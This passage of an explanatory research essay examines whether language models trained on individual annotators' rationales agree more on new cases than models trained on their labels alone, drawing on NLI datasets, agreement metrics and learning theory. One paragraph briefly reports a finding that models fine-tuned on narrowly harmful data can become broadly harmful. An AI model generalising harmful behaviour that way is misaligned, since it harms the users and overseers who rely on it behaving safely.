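# Training on Rationales Rather Than Verdicts: Do Models Trained on Disagreeing Annotators Become More Alike?

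## What are rationales and verdicts, and how is similarity between models measured?

Many AI systems learn from judgments made by people called annotators. An annotator might mark a comment as hateful or harmless, or pick the better of two chatbot answers, and a model trained on thousands of these judgments learns to judge new cases. Annotators often disagree, and their labels do not show why. Some researchers therefore collect both the *verdict*, which is the judgment itself (a label, a score or a choice between two answers), and the *rationale*, which is the annotator's reason for it. Much of the literature calls rationales "explanations".

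Suppose a separate model is trained for each annotator. Would models trained on the annotators' explanations (rationales) agree on new cases more often than models trained on the same annotators' labels alone (verdicts)? No published study appears to have made that comparison, so the answer has to come from experiments that each test part of it. The answer also depends on what counts as a rationale and what counts as similar.

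### One pair of sentences, three verdicts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or neither (neutral). *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 sentence pairs, each labelled by at least ten annotators who also explained their choices. In one pair, the first sentence contains the phrase "a brilliantly innocuous metaphor, devised by a master manipulator", and the second is "The simile was created by the manipulator." Three annotators highlighted the same two words but each chose a different label.

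| Verdict | Highlighted words | Free-text reason (paraphrased) | A general principle that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | metaphor, simile | Every metaphor is a kind of simile, so the statement must be true | A statement is true if the thing described falls under its terms |
| Neutral | metaphor, simile | The two differ; he certainly devised a metaphor and may have devised a simile too | Whatever a text leaves unmentioned stays open |
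| Contradiction | metaphor, simile | The text describes a metaphor, and a simile is another figure of speech | A statement that swaps in a different thing is false |

The principles in the last column are invented for illustration; the annotators wrote only the first three columns.

For this pair, the highlights would give three models the same extra material, while the free-text reasons would give each model something different. Annotators' highlights seldom matched this closely, and agreement on them was low across LiveNLI, but the case shows that a highlight marks the evidence without explaining how it leads to the verdict.

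Highlights and free text are the two most common forms of rationale. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets and adds a smaller third group, structured explanations. Annotators write these under constraints, for instance as a chain of facts. Free text can also bring in knowledge that the item lacks. In one of the paper's examples, a dog runs on a track in the first sentence and around his yard in the second, and the annotator explains the contradiction by noting that "a race track is not usually in someone's yard". A general principle also applies to cases the annotator has never seen. Some developers train their models to follow a constitution, which is a written statement of such principles.

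### Annotators and majority voting

Annotators may be paid crowdworkers, students, specialists or the researchers themselves. Jiang and colleagues hired 48 native English speakers through Surge AI at $0.60 an item. For a newer dataset, described in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) recruited 22 people, including 14 first-year master's students in computer science and three of the paper's authors. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of the datasets did not report annotators' demographics.

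Researchers have usually handled disagreement by collecting several labels per item and keeping the most common one. *Web(er) of Hate* counted 48 datasets that use a simple majority rule, 27 that bring in annotators from outside the original pool, and 9 that discard disputed items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, that each item has one correct label and dissent is noise. Dawid and Skene formalized the assumption in a 1979 model in which each item has a hidden true label and each annotator has error rates to estimate. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces a whole family of methods back to this model. The assumption is reasonable where the guidelines prescribe a single reading and the annotators' job is to apply it.

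For many tasks, the assumption that disagreement between annotators is error has not held up well. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed in 2019 that disagreement over NLI items persists as more ratings are collected, which carelessness alone doesn't easily explain. Jiang and colleagues found the same thing by accident. To catch inattentive workers, they had included 12 items on which five earlier annotators were unanimous, but the new annotators disagreed on those items too and gave sensible reasons. One item mentions wax models on display in a museum and asks whether thousands of people come to see them. All five earlier annotators had chosen neutral. In the new round, 23% of the weight went to entailment, and one annotator reasoned that museums generally draw crowds. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, adds a political objection, arguing that majority voting silences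 minority views, especially in judgments of toxicity and safety.

Many researchers now use Barbara Plank's term *human label variation* for disagreement that reflects real differences in interpretation or values. Some disagreement still comes from error or bad task design. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists flawed annotation tasks, ambiguous text and annotators' perspectives as separate sources. In the later version of the LiveNLI paper, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), Jiang and colleagues used annotators' written reasons to trace six responses to misreading. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. A model of one annotator learns from these errors and inconsistencies as well as from the annotator's actual views.

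### Reasons given with the label and reasons supplied later

In e-SNLI, the best-known collection of NLI explanations, people explained labels that others had already assigned. They may not have agreed with those labels, and annotators outvoted by the majority did not explain theirs. Jiang and colleagues call an explanation "ecologically valid" when the same annotator provides both the label and the reason. LiveNLI meets that condition, as do the dataset of Riedler and colleagues and VariErr, a set of 500 NLI items that four annotators each labelled and explained. Only data of this kind can be used to train one model per annotator. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* that e-SNLI also lacks annotator identifiers.

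*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats VariErr's explanations as a record of what annotators were thinking as they labelled, free of later rationalisation. An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, suggests more caution. Fifty participants repeatedly picked the better of two AI answers and then justified the choice on the next page. On four trials each, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some wrote justifications that fitted only the rejected answer. They wrote these moments after choosing, so giving a reason promptly does not guarantee that it is the real one.

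Ordinary annotation involves no such trick, and the result does not show that the reasons in VariErr or LiveNLI are false. False reasons may not matter much for training, because a model learns from the text of a reason whether or not that reason produced the verdict. It matters more here whether the reasons differ between annotators in a way the model can learn.

### Training on labels and training on reasons

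In supervised fine-tuning, developers take an existing model and train it further to reproduce example outputs. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, did this separately for each of VariErr's four annotators. They left the base model's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, an adapter, on one annotator's data at a time. For annotator *a*, the training minimises

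$$L(a) = -\sum_i \log \pi_a(z_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a sentence pair, $z_i$ is what the annotator produced for it, and $\pi_a$ is the probability that the adapted model assigns to that output. To train on labels alone, set $z$ to the label $y$. To train on labels and reasons, set $z$ to the label followed by the explanation $e$. The log-probability then splits in two:

$$\log \pi_a(y, e \mid x) = \log \pi_a(y \mid x) + \log \pi_a(e \mid x, y)$$

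The first term is the label-only objective. The second rewards the model for writing what this annotator would write in support of that label. If the reason comes before the label, the model instead learns to judge after writing a reason. Explanations in LiveNLI average almost 29 tokens (roughly words), while a label takes up very few, so most of the training signal concerns the explanation unless developers reweight the terms. Chen and colleagues trained only on labels with explanations in their main experiments, so those experiments cover only half of the comparison this question requires.

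One method in *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses highlights to train a classifier's attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly the model draws on each word. It adds a penalty to the usual label loss when those weights differ from the words that people highlighted. Muscato and colleagues first pooled the annotators' highlights and labels. A "hard" highlight keeps the words that most annotators picked, while a "soft" one gives each word a graded weight. A soft label likewise records a two-to-one split as 0.67 and 0.33. Soft targets preserve the amount of disagreement but train a single model, so there is no second model to compare it with.

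### Measuring whether two models agree

*Convergence* means that models trained on different annotators give the same verdicts on new cases more often. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two models' verdicts match. Its weakness is that some matches come about by chance, and a lopsided set of labels produces a great many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

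Expected agreement is what two models would reach if each kept its overall label proportions but handed out labels without regard to the case.

Suppose two moderation models each remove half of all posts and agree on 80% of them. By chance, they would both remove 25% of posts and both keep another 25%, for an expected agreement of 50%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If two models instead each remove 90% of posts and agree on 84%, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The second pair has higher raw agreement but a much lower kappa, because chance accounts for nearly all of its agreement. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was smaller in a study by Riedler and colleagues, where two of the researchers sorted the same 101 pairs of explanations and agreed on 89.1%.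 Their kappa was 0.74, which implies an expected agreement of around 58%.

The correction matters for convergence because training on rationales might push every model towards the most common label. Raw agreement would then rise without the models getting any closer on the cases that divide the annotators. We can't rule this out if a study reports only raw agreement.

Sometimes the thing to compare is a spread of labels, such as the votes of ten annotators or the probabilities a model assigns. Total variation distance does this for two distributions *p* and *q*:

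$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On the metaphor item, LiveNLI's annotators split 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 over entailment, neutral and contradiction. Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict the split, and it gave 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. The differences are 0.37, 0.22 and 0.15, and half their sum is 0.37. The distance has to be computed item by item, because two models that remove opposite halves of the posts have identical overall proportions but never agree.

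All these measures concern verdicts. Two models can also resemble each other in wording, which Chen and colleagues score separately. They use one set of measures for matching labels, another for overlap with the annotator's written explanation, and a third for whether a batch of outputs is recognisable as a particular annotator's. They warn that overlap scores reward content that any two explanations of the same item will share. In the metaphor example, all three reasons are about metaphors and similes, but they support three incompatible verdicts.

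Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that, under certain conditions, independently trained neural networks make closely matching predictions even though their parameters differ arbitrarily. Matching verdicts are therefore not evidence that two models are similar internally.

### Identical data, different models

Two models can disagree even when they learned from the same annotator. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of some weights and the order of the examples, and a neural network can usually fit the same data about equally well in many ways. Researchers call the resulting conflict between predictions *predictive multiplicity*.

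Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often equally accurate models disagree because of chance differences in training. For each combination of medical image dataset and network design, they trained 50 models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained network and varying only the random starting values of the last layer. In nearly every combination, statistical tests found no difference in accuracy among the 50. Yet at least one model disagreed with the others on 1.2% to 50% of images, depending on the combination. Any two of the models would disagree less often. These figures are for image classifiers and do not carry over to language models trained on annotators' labels, but chance differences in training can make those models disagree too.

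Lockfisch and colleagues also found that where a larger network was more accurate, its predictions varied less from run to run. If rationales help each model learn its own annotator better, two models trained on different annotators may therefore disagree less often merely because each has become less erratic. This could be mistaken for the models learning more similar judgments.

The **annotator gap** is cross-annotator disagreement minus within-annotator disagreement, which directly measures how often models differ by chance. *Cross-annotator disagreement* is how often two models trained on different annotators' data differ on new cases. *Within-annotator disagreement* is the same rate, on the same cases, for two models trained separately on one annotator's data.

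Suppose, with made-up numbers, that models trained on different annotators' bare labels disagree on 30% of cases, while models trained on the same annotator's labels disagree on 12%, a gap of 18 points. When reasons are added to the labels, these figures fall to 24% and 6%. Agreement between different annotators' models has risen from 70% to 76%, but the gap is still 18 points, so the rise comes from steadier training and the annotators' influence is as large as before.

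Some of the gap may reflect annotators' careless mistakes rather than differences in their values. Two models trained on the same annotator's data both inherit that annotator's mistakes, whereas a second annotator's data contains different ones. Separating mistakes from values would require annotators to judge the same items twice. VariErr comes close to this. Two months after labelling, its annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations again under blinded conditions.

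## Why could training on reasons bring models together or drive them apart?

A few labels are seldom enough to determine which rule an annotator was following. If a moderator removes one abusive post and keeps one harmless post, many rules would give those two verdicts, and two models trained on them can learn different rules by chance. Researchers call such a problem underspecified, as in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found higher agreement among models trained with reasons, and argues that models trained without them have "too much freedom in choosing their decision functions".

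Training on reasons could bring models together because a reason eliminates some of the rules that fit the labels. For example, "I removed it because it threatens someone" excludes every rule that doesn't depend on threats. With fewer possible rules, models have fewer ways to differ. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) tested something similar on simulated agents that had to learn which property of an object mattered. In simple tasks, explanations sped up learning when the relevant property was shape or texture, which were hard for the agents to learn, but made no difference when it was position or colour. When more than one property predicted success during training, explanations could also steer how the agents generalised.

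All of this is compatible with the argument against convergence, which is that annotators may be following different rules. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a viewer who tells an electronic assistant that they liked a film and adds, "I really like John Hurt". That remark can be far more useful than the thumbs-up for recommending the next film. Suppose a second viewer liked the same film for its photography. A system that learned only from the two identical thumbs-ups would have no grounds for treating the viewers differently, but one that also learned from their remarks would.

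So training on reasons can remove accidental differences between models while exposing real differences between annotators. Which effect is larger depends on how much of each kind of difference there was to begin with, and a small example lets us calculate both effects.

### An invented example with seven rules

In this made-up example, posts may contain an insult, a threat or profanity, in any combination, which gives eight kinds of post, all equally common. A rule removes a post if it contains any feature from a given set. There are seven possible rules, one for each non-empty set of features. Annotator A removes posts for insults or threats. Annotator B removes posts for threats but not for insults.

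Each annotator labels the same two posts. One has all three features, and both annotators remove it. The other has none, and both keep it. All seven rules fit these labels, so a learner that sees only the labels has to choose among all seven. Suppose it chooses at random. The chance that two such learners disagree about a post depends on how many features the post has:

| Features in the post | Number of such posts | Rules that remove it | Chance that two learners disagree |
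|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 4 of 7 | 2 × 4/7 × 3/7 = 24/49 |
| Two | 3 | 6 of 7 | 2 × 6/7 × 1/7 = 12/49 |
| Three | 1 | 7 of 7 | 0 |

Averaging over the eight posts gives

$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac{24}{49} + 3 \times \tfrac{12}{49}}{8} = \frac{108}{392} \approx 27.6\%$$

Annotators A and B supplied identical labels, so two learners disagree at the same rate whether or not they share an annotator. Within-annotator and cross-annotator disagreement are both 27.6%, and the annotator gap is zero.

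Now suppose the annotators add truthful and complete reasons. A writes that insults and threats are the only grounds for removal, and B writes that threats are the only grounds. Each learner is left with one possible rule. Two learners trained on A's data now always agree, so within-annotator disagreement falls to 0. A learner trained on A's data and one trained on B's disagree on two of the eight posts (25%), the one with only an insult and the one with an insult and profanity. The annotator gap rises from 0 to 25 points, although raw disagreement between A's and B's models falls slightly. A study that reported only raw disagreement would show slight convergence, even though the models went from reflecting none of the difference between A and B to reflecting all of it.

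Two changes to the set-up, made separately or together, give three more cases. The annotators might share a rule, and the learners might share a bias towards the broadest rule that fits, which in this example is "remove if there is an insult, a threat or profanity".

| Annotators' rules | How learners choose among rules that fit | Cross-annotator disagreement, labels only | With complete reasons | Change in annotator gap |
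|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | At random | 27.6% | 25% | 0 to 25 points |
| Same | At random | 27.6% | 0% | None |
| Different | Broadest rule | 0% | 25% | 0 to 25 points |
| Same | Broadest rule | 0% | 0% | None |

Reasons bring models together most when the annotators share an underlying rule and the learners would otherwise have guessed. They drive models apart when the annotators follow different rules and the learners would otherwise have used the same default. Any tie-break that both learners share would make them agree, not only a preference for the broadest rule. In the last row, unless the annotators' rule happens to be the broadest one, reasons move both models from the default to the right rule, which makes them more accurate but no more alike.

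A fairly weak shared bias is enough to reverse the direction in the first row. Suppose each learner takes the broadest rule outright with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random from all seven. Writing *u* for 1 − *q*, disagreement from labels alone becomes

$$\frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{4u}{7} - \frac{10u^2}{49}\right)$$

which drops below 25% once *q* passes about 0.17. Beyond that point, adding reasons raises cross-annotator disagreement. The threshold depends on how far apart the annotators are. If A removed only insults and B only threats, their rules would differ on half of all posts, and reasons would raise disagreement even among learners with no shared bias at all.

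The example also uses only two labels per annotator. If both annotators label a third post that contains only an insult, A removes it and B keeps it, so the labels alone begin to distinguish them. With random choice among the remaining rules, cross-annotator disagreement is 36.5% and within-annotator disagreement averages 19.7%, a gap of about 17 points. Complete reasons would then cut cross-annotator disagreement to 25% and widen the gap to 25 points. With enough well-chosen labels, reasons would add nothing. Real annotators label hundreds of items, so a fair comparison has to account for the information already in the labels.

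### What happens when reasons are incomplete

The calculation so far assumes that each annotator states the entire rule, but people more often explain the case in front of them. Suppose both annotators justify removing the three-feature post by writing "it contains a threat". That is true for both, but it fits all four rules that include threats. Learners that choose among those four at random disagree on 17.2% of posts, whoever their annotator is. Disagreement between the models has fallen from 27.6% to 17.2%, but the gap is still zero because A left out the insult, the part of A's rule that B doesn't share.

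Incomplete reasons can also create a gap where none should exist. Suppose both annotators follow A's rule, insult or threat, but one cites the insult and the other cites the threat. Learners trained on the same annotator again disagree on 17.2% of posts, while learners trained on different annotators disagree on 25%. The gap of about 8 points comes entirely from which half of the shared rule each annotator cited. Researchers might well mistake this gap for a difference in values.

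*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) examined rationales in the form of highlighted words in three datasets and found that some give a model enough information to predict the label while others don't. It also found that training a model to reproduce the highlights as accurately as possible is not necessarily the best way to improve its verdicts. The paper's adjusted training methods raised accuracy by 3% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. That gain is useful but far smaller than we would expect from a learner that could infer the rule directly from the rationales.

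Irrelevant material can also make a rationale less useful. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) analyses models that learn from people's choices between two answers, and concludes that rationales reduce the data needed when they contain little beyond what predicts the choice. In its experiments, general rationales were more data-efficient than detailed ones, and irrelevant rationales hampered learning. So a longer reason isn't necessarily more complete. An annotator who adds three sentences about a post's topic may give the model more to imitate but no more information about the rule.

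### Which case resembles two copies of one pretrained model?

Researchers would probably build the models by fine-tuning a separate copy of one pretrained language model on each annotator's data, as Chen and colleagues did. Every learner has *inductive biases*, tendencies to favour some solutions over others, which influence the rules it learns. Copies of one pretrained network start with the same biases, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretraining can make these very different from the biases of a network trained from scratch.

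Pretrained models have strong preferences of this kind. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well, then tested which feature the models used. They strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Adding an instruction, or label words that hinted at the intended feature, could shift the preference, though strong preferences were hard to overcome. The models saw the examples in a prompt and were not trained on them, so the result applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

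*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for every combination. It then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same odds are worded differently. Models with the same pretrained base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. On the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter groups, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. All three scores are low, so the groups overlap considerably, but the ordering held on every clustering measure used and again in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned. The datasets contained general instructions and were not designed to teach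 the tested biases. The experiment therefore measured behaviour that the fine-tuning data did little to determine, which is where a shared default should matter most.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, isolated the effect of pretraining on a much smaller scale. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of this kind, the median model reached 89% accuracy. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models had finished pretraining with nearly equal losses. Yang and Park also repeated the fine-tuning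 fourteen times for each of seven pretrained models, changing the data order each time. This made much less difference, and only the borderline models varied much.

The fine-tuning data allowed several ways of handling the mixed cases, and pretraining largely determined which one the model learned. Two copies of the same pretrained model would therefore learn the same one. But Yang and Park measured accuracy, not whether two models gave the same answers, and none of their models learned from annotators who disagreed.

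There is some evidence that the shared bias can favour broad rules. Models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data sometimes become harmful across unrelated settings. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that such models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is a more stable and efficient solution. This finding covers only one kind of behaviour, and a moderation model might not stretch "remove threats" to cover profanity in the same way.

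Models fine-tuned from the same base model can still differ by chance. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five random seeds on standard language tests and found that results varied widely between seeds on some of them. On one test of textual entailment, the variance in accuracy was 18.22, a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Copies of a pretrained model therefore fall somewhere between choosing at random and fully sharing a default.

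On this evidence they are probably nearer to the shared default, and the invented example suggests that they need not be very near it for reasons to increase disagreement. Where annotators hold different rules and state them fully, training on reasons is more likely to drive copies of one model apart. If the reasons are incomplete, the same default can cancel their effect. "It contains a threat" is compatible with the broadest rule, so two learners that favour that rule will keep choosing it and agree as before. The same would happen if the default were strong enough to persist despite explicit reasons.

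### How much data do reasons save?

Learning theorists have worked out the elimination of wrong rules in detail. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, study a learner that sees, for each input, both the correct output and the chain of thought that led to it. Their central quantity measures how easily such examples distinguish two candidate rules:

$$I(h_1, h_2) = -\log \Pr[\,h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ give the same output and the same reasoning}\,]$$

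If two rules often give the same verdict but seldom for the same reason, this number is large, and a few examples are enough to tell them apart. Let $I(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest value of $I$ between the correct rule and any rule that gets more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of verdicts wrong. To get the error down to $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{\log |H| + \log (1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

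examples, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules. With labels alone, the standard bound has the same numerator, divided by $\varepsilon$. The proof is short. A wrong rule with error above $\varepsilon$ survives one example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, so it survives $m$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-m I(\varepsilon)}$, and the formula makes that small enough for all the wrong rules together.

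To illustrate the quantity with the invented example, suppose A explains each verdict by listing the forbidden features in the post, and the posts are drawn at random from the eight kinds. B's rule gives A's verdict on six of the eight kinds, but it gives both A's verdict and A's list on only the four without an insult. The probability that B's rule still fits A's data after *m* posts is therefore 0.75 to the power *m* with verdicts alone, and 0.5 to the power *m* with reasons. Getting it below 5% takes 11 posts with verdicts alone or 5 with reasons.

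Altabaa and colleagues found much larger reductions in the data needed in some simulations. One used finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and then accept or reject it. The sequence of internal states served as the reasoning. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that reasoning would cut the data needed by a factor of about 600, and the simulated learners needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples. In another simulation, where a simple threshold rule generated a sequence one bit at a time, the predicted factor was about 6 and the observed factor was about 5.

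These savings depend on how the reasoning relates to the output. If every reason states the whole rule, one example is enough. If the reasoning varies independently of the output, it saves nothing. In this theory, reasons can't hurt as long as some candidate rule fits both the outputs and the reasoning. If no candidate fits the reasoning, a learner that tries to match it may pass over a rule that would have predicted every output correctly. This could happen when annotators' stated reasons are rationalisations.

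Dasgupta and colleagues proved a limit on the number of mistakes a learner makes when it is given a different kind of reason. Their learner classifies one item at a time and justifies each guess by pointing to a similar item it has already seen. If it calls a seahorse a mammal because a seahorse resembles a horse, the teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that separates the two, "lives in water". They assume that the items fall into *m* groups, each with a single label, and that one feature is always enough to separate two groups with different labels. The learner keeps a list of conditions for each group it has met, and every mistake adds one condition to one list. There are at most *m* lists with at most *m* conditions each, so the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, however many features the items have. In a demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features, it made 14 mistakes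 before settling on a classifier.

For rules like those of A and B, a variant of the method makes at most $m(k+1)$ mistakes, where *m* is the number of alternatives in the rule and *k* is the number of features in each. A's rule has two alternatives of one feature each, so the limit is four mistakes. For B's rule, it is two. Both limits would hold even if posts had a million other features that the annotators ignored.

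In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) construct a learning problem in which a learner that receives reasons makes at most one mistake, while a learner that receives only labels can make any number of mistakes. The problem is artificial, so it doesn't show how large the difference typically is.

Training on reasons doesn't always greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that for a broad class of step-by-step rules, this number doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, provided the learner sees every step. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) summarises work finding that with only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to the length or hardly at all, depending on the class. It also reports a result from reinforcement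 learning, where models learn from rewards, that feedback on outcomes alone is not statistically harder to learn from than feedback on each step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

### What the assumption of one correct target leaves out

The guarantees from Altabaa and colleagues and from Dasgupta and colleagues assume that a single correct target generated the training data, and they bound the learner's error relative to that target. They therefore cover accidental disagreement, which arises when models learn the same target imperfectly. If two models trained on one annotator's data each come within 1% of that annotator's rule, they can disagree with each other on at most 2% of cases. Training on reasons is an efficient way to reach that accuracy.

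Two annotators who hold different rules amount to two targets. The theorems can still be applied to each annotator separately and the results combined. Let $\Delta$ be the share of cases on which the annotators' own rules differ, and let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the errors of the two models, each measured against its own annotator. Then

$$\Delta - \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B \;\le\; \text{cross-annotator disagreement} \;\le\; \Delta + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$$

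because the models can depart from $\Delta$ only on cases where at least one of them departs from its annotator. Good reasons shrink both errors, so they push disagreement between the models towards $\Delta$. That is a fall if chance had put the models further apart than the annotators, and a rise if a shared default had kept them closer together.

A shared default also affects annotators unequally. In an extension of their theory, Altabaa and colleagues consider a learner with a *prior*, a probability assigned to each rule before any data arrive, which selects the most probable rule that fits the data. The number of examples needed then grows with $\log(1/p)$, where *p* is the prior probability of the correct rule. A model therefore needs more examples to learn an annotator's unusual views, and until it has them it may follow the default. Reasons divide the number of examples needed by the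 same kind of factor, so in these bounds they save the most examples for the annotators furthest from the default. If that carries over to real models, adding reasons would move those annotators' models the most.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of a single source, but its reasoners always reach the same answer by different steps, so it doesn't cover annotators who disagree on verdicts. Learning from any one reasoner is easy, but learning from a mixture can be computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions, even with only two reasoners. This is an argument for training one model per annotator instead of pooling everyone's reasons. The set-up also shows that different reasons need not mean different verdicts, since $\Delta$ is zero by definition.

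*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) shows that learning still succeeds when the teacher makes mistakes, under assumptions like those of Dasgupta and colleagues. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this isn't true for every kind of teacher. Both papers treat departures from the target as errors, but an annotator who removes threats and tolerates insults isn't making an error. The size of $\Delta$ depends on whether people who give different verdicts are following different rules, which only evidence about the annotators can settle.

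## Do people who disagree on a verdict agree on the reasons?

Models that accurately learn their annotators' rules give different verdicts about as often as the rules do. The annotators' verdicts alone are a poor guide to how often the rules conflict, since two people who label a post differently may follow different rules, or follow the same rule but read the post differently. Training on reasons gives models more in common if their annotators mostly share reasons despite disagreeing on verdicts, but more ways to differ if the annotators' reasons differ even more than their verdicts.

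Studies of annotators can measure this before anyone trains a model, although they only show what the training data would contain.

### Eight kinds of reason

Hong and colleagues compared agreement on labels with agreement on reasons in LiveNLI and VariErr, where annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. They sorted every explanation into one of eight kinds. Six kinds rely on the text:

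- coreference (who or what a word refers to)
- syntax
- word meaning
- pragmatics (what a speaker implies)
- logical conflict
- absence of mention, where the annotator points out that the text doesn't address the matter

The other two rely on outside knowledge, either facts or inferences about what is likely. One trained annotator sorted all the explanations. As a check, a second sorted 100 from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 on LiveNLI and 0.79 on VariErr.

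Hong and colleagues compared all four annotators in VariErr and, in LiveNLI, which has a larger pool, the four who shared the most items (115). They grouped the items by how the four labels split and scored how much the annotators' kinds of reasons overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

| How the four labels split | Share of VariErr items | Overlap in kinds of reason | Share of LiveNLI items | Overlap in kinds of reason |
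|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 44% | 0.76 | 22% | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 29% | 0.60 | 35% | 0.56 |
| Two and two | 23% | 0.56 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 4% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.54 |

Annotators who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reason, and annotators who split across three labels still gave overlapping reasons about half the time. As labels diverge, this overlap falls steadily in VariErr but barely changes in LiveNLI, so in LiveNLI four people's agreement on a label is very weak evidence that they agreed on the reasons.

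Hong and colleagues don't report how often two annotators share a label or a kind of reason, but their tables allow an estimate. Four annotators make six pairs. All six pairs share a label when the vote is unanimous, three do when it splits three to one, two when it splits two and two, and one when three different labels appear. Weighting these counts by how common each split is gives the share of pairs with the same label, and weighting the overlap scores the same way gives a rough share with the same kind of reason. The level expected by chance comes from how often each annotator used each label and each kind of reason.

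| Dataset | Same label | Expected by chance | Kappa | Same kind of reason | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | 67% | 39% | 0.45 | 66% | 23% | 0.55 |
| LiveNLI | 50% | 33% | 0.26 | 58% | 18% | 0.49 |

On the raw figures, annotators share kinds of reason about as often as labels in VariErr and somewhat more often in LiveNLI. After the correction for chance, they agree more on kinds of reason in both datasets. This is some support for convergence, but I wouldn't lean on it

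 too heavily. The overlap score probably gives partial credit when someone offered several explanations, which would overstate exact matches.

The kinds of reason are also very broad. In one item, the second sentence says that a woman "was trying to be desecrate". One annotator chose neutral because the second sentence is nonsense, and another because the first sentence doesn't mention desecration. Both explanations count as absence of mention. A scheme with twenty narrower kinds would produce less raw agreement from the same explanations.

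Hong and colleagues also measured how similar the explanations were in meaning, using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. In VariErr, average similarity was 53 out of 100 when all four labels matched and 48 when they split three ways. In LiveNLI, the figures were 58 and 54. Explanations of the same item share its subject matter whichever label they support, so these small differences don't show that annotators who disagree reason alike.

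### One statement about an author's hunches

Labels and kinds of reason are only loosely related, as an item that appears in both datasets shows. In its first sentence, an author begins with "a set of hunches or hypotheses" about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. According to the second, the hunches weren't realistic. Eight annotators judged the pair.

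| Annotators | Label | Reason (paraphrased) | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in LiveNLI, three in VariErr | Neutral | The text doesn't tell us whether the hunches were realistic | Absence of mention |
| One in LiveNLI | Contradiction | The text doesn't state that the hunches were unrealistic | Absence of mention |
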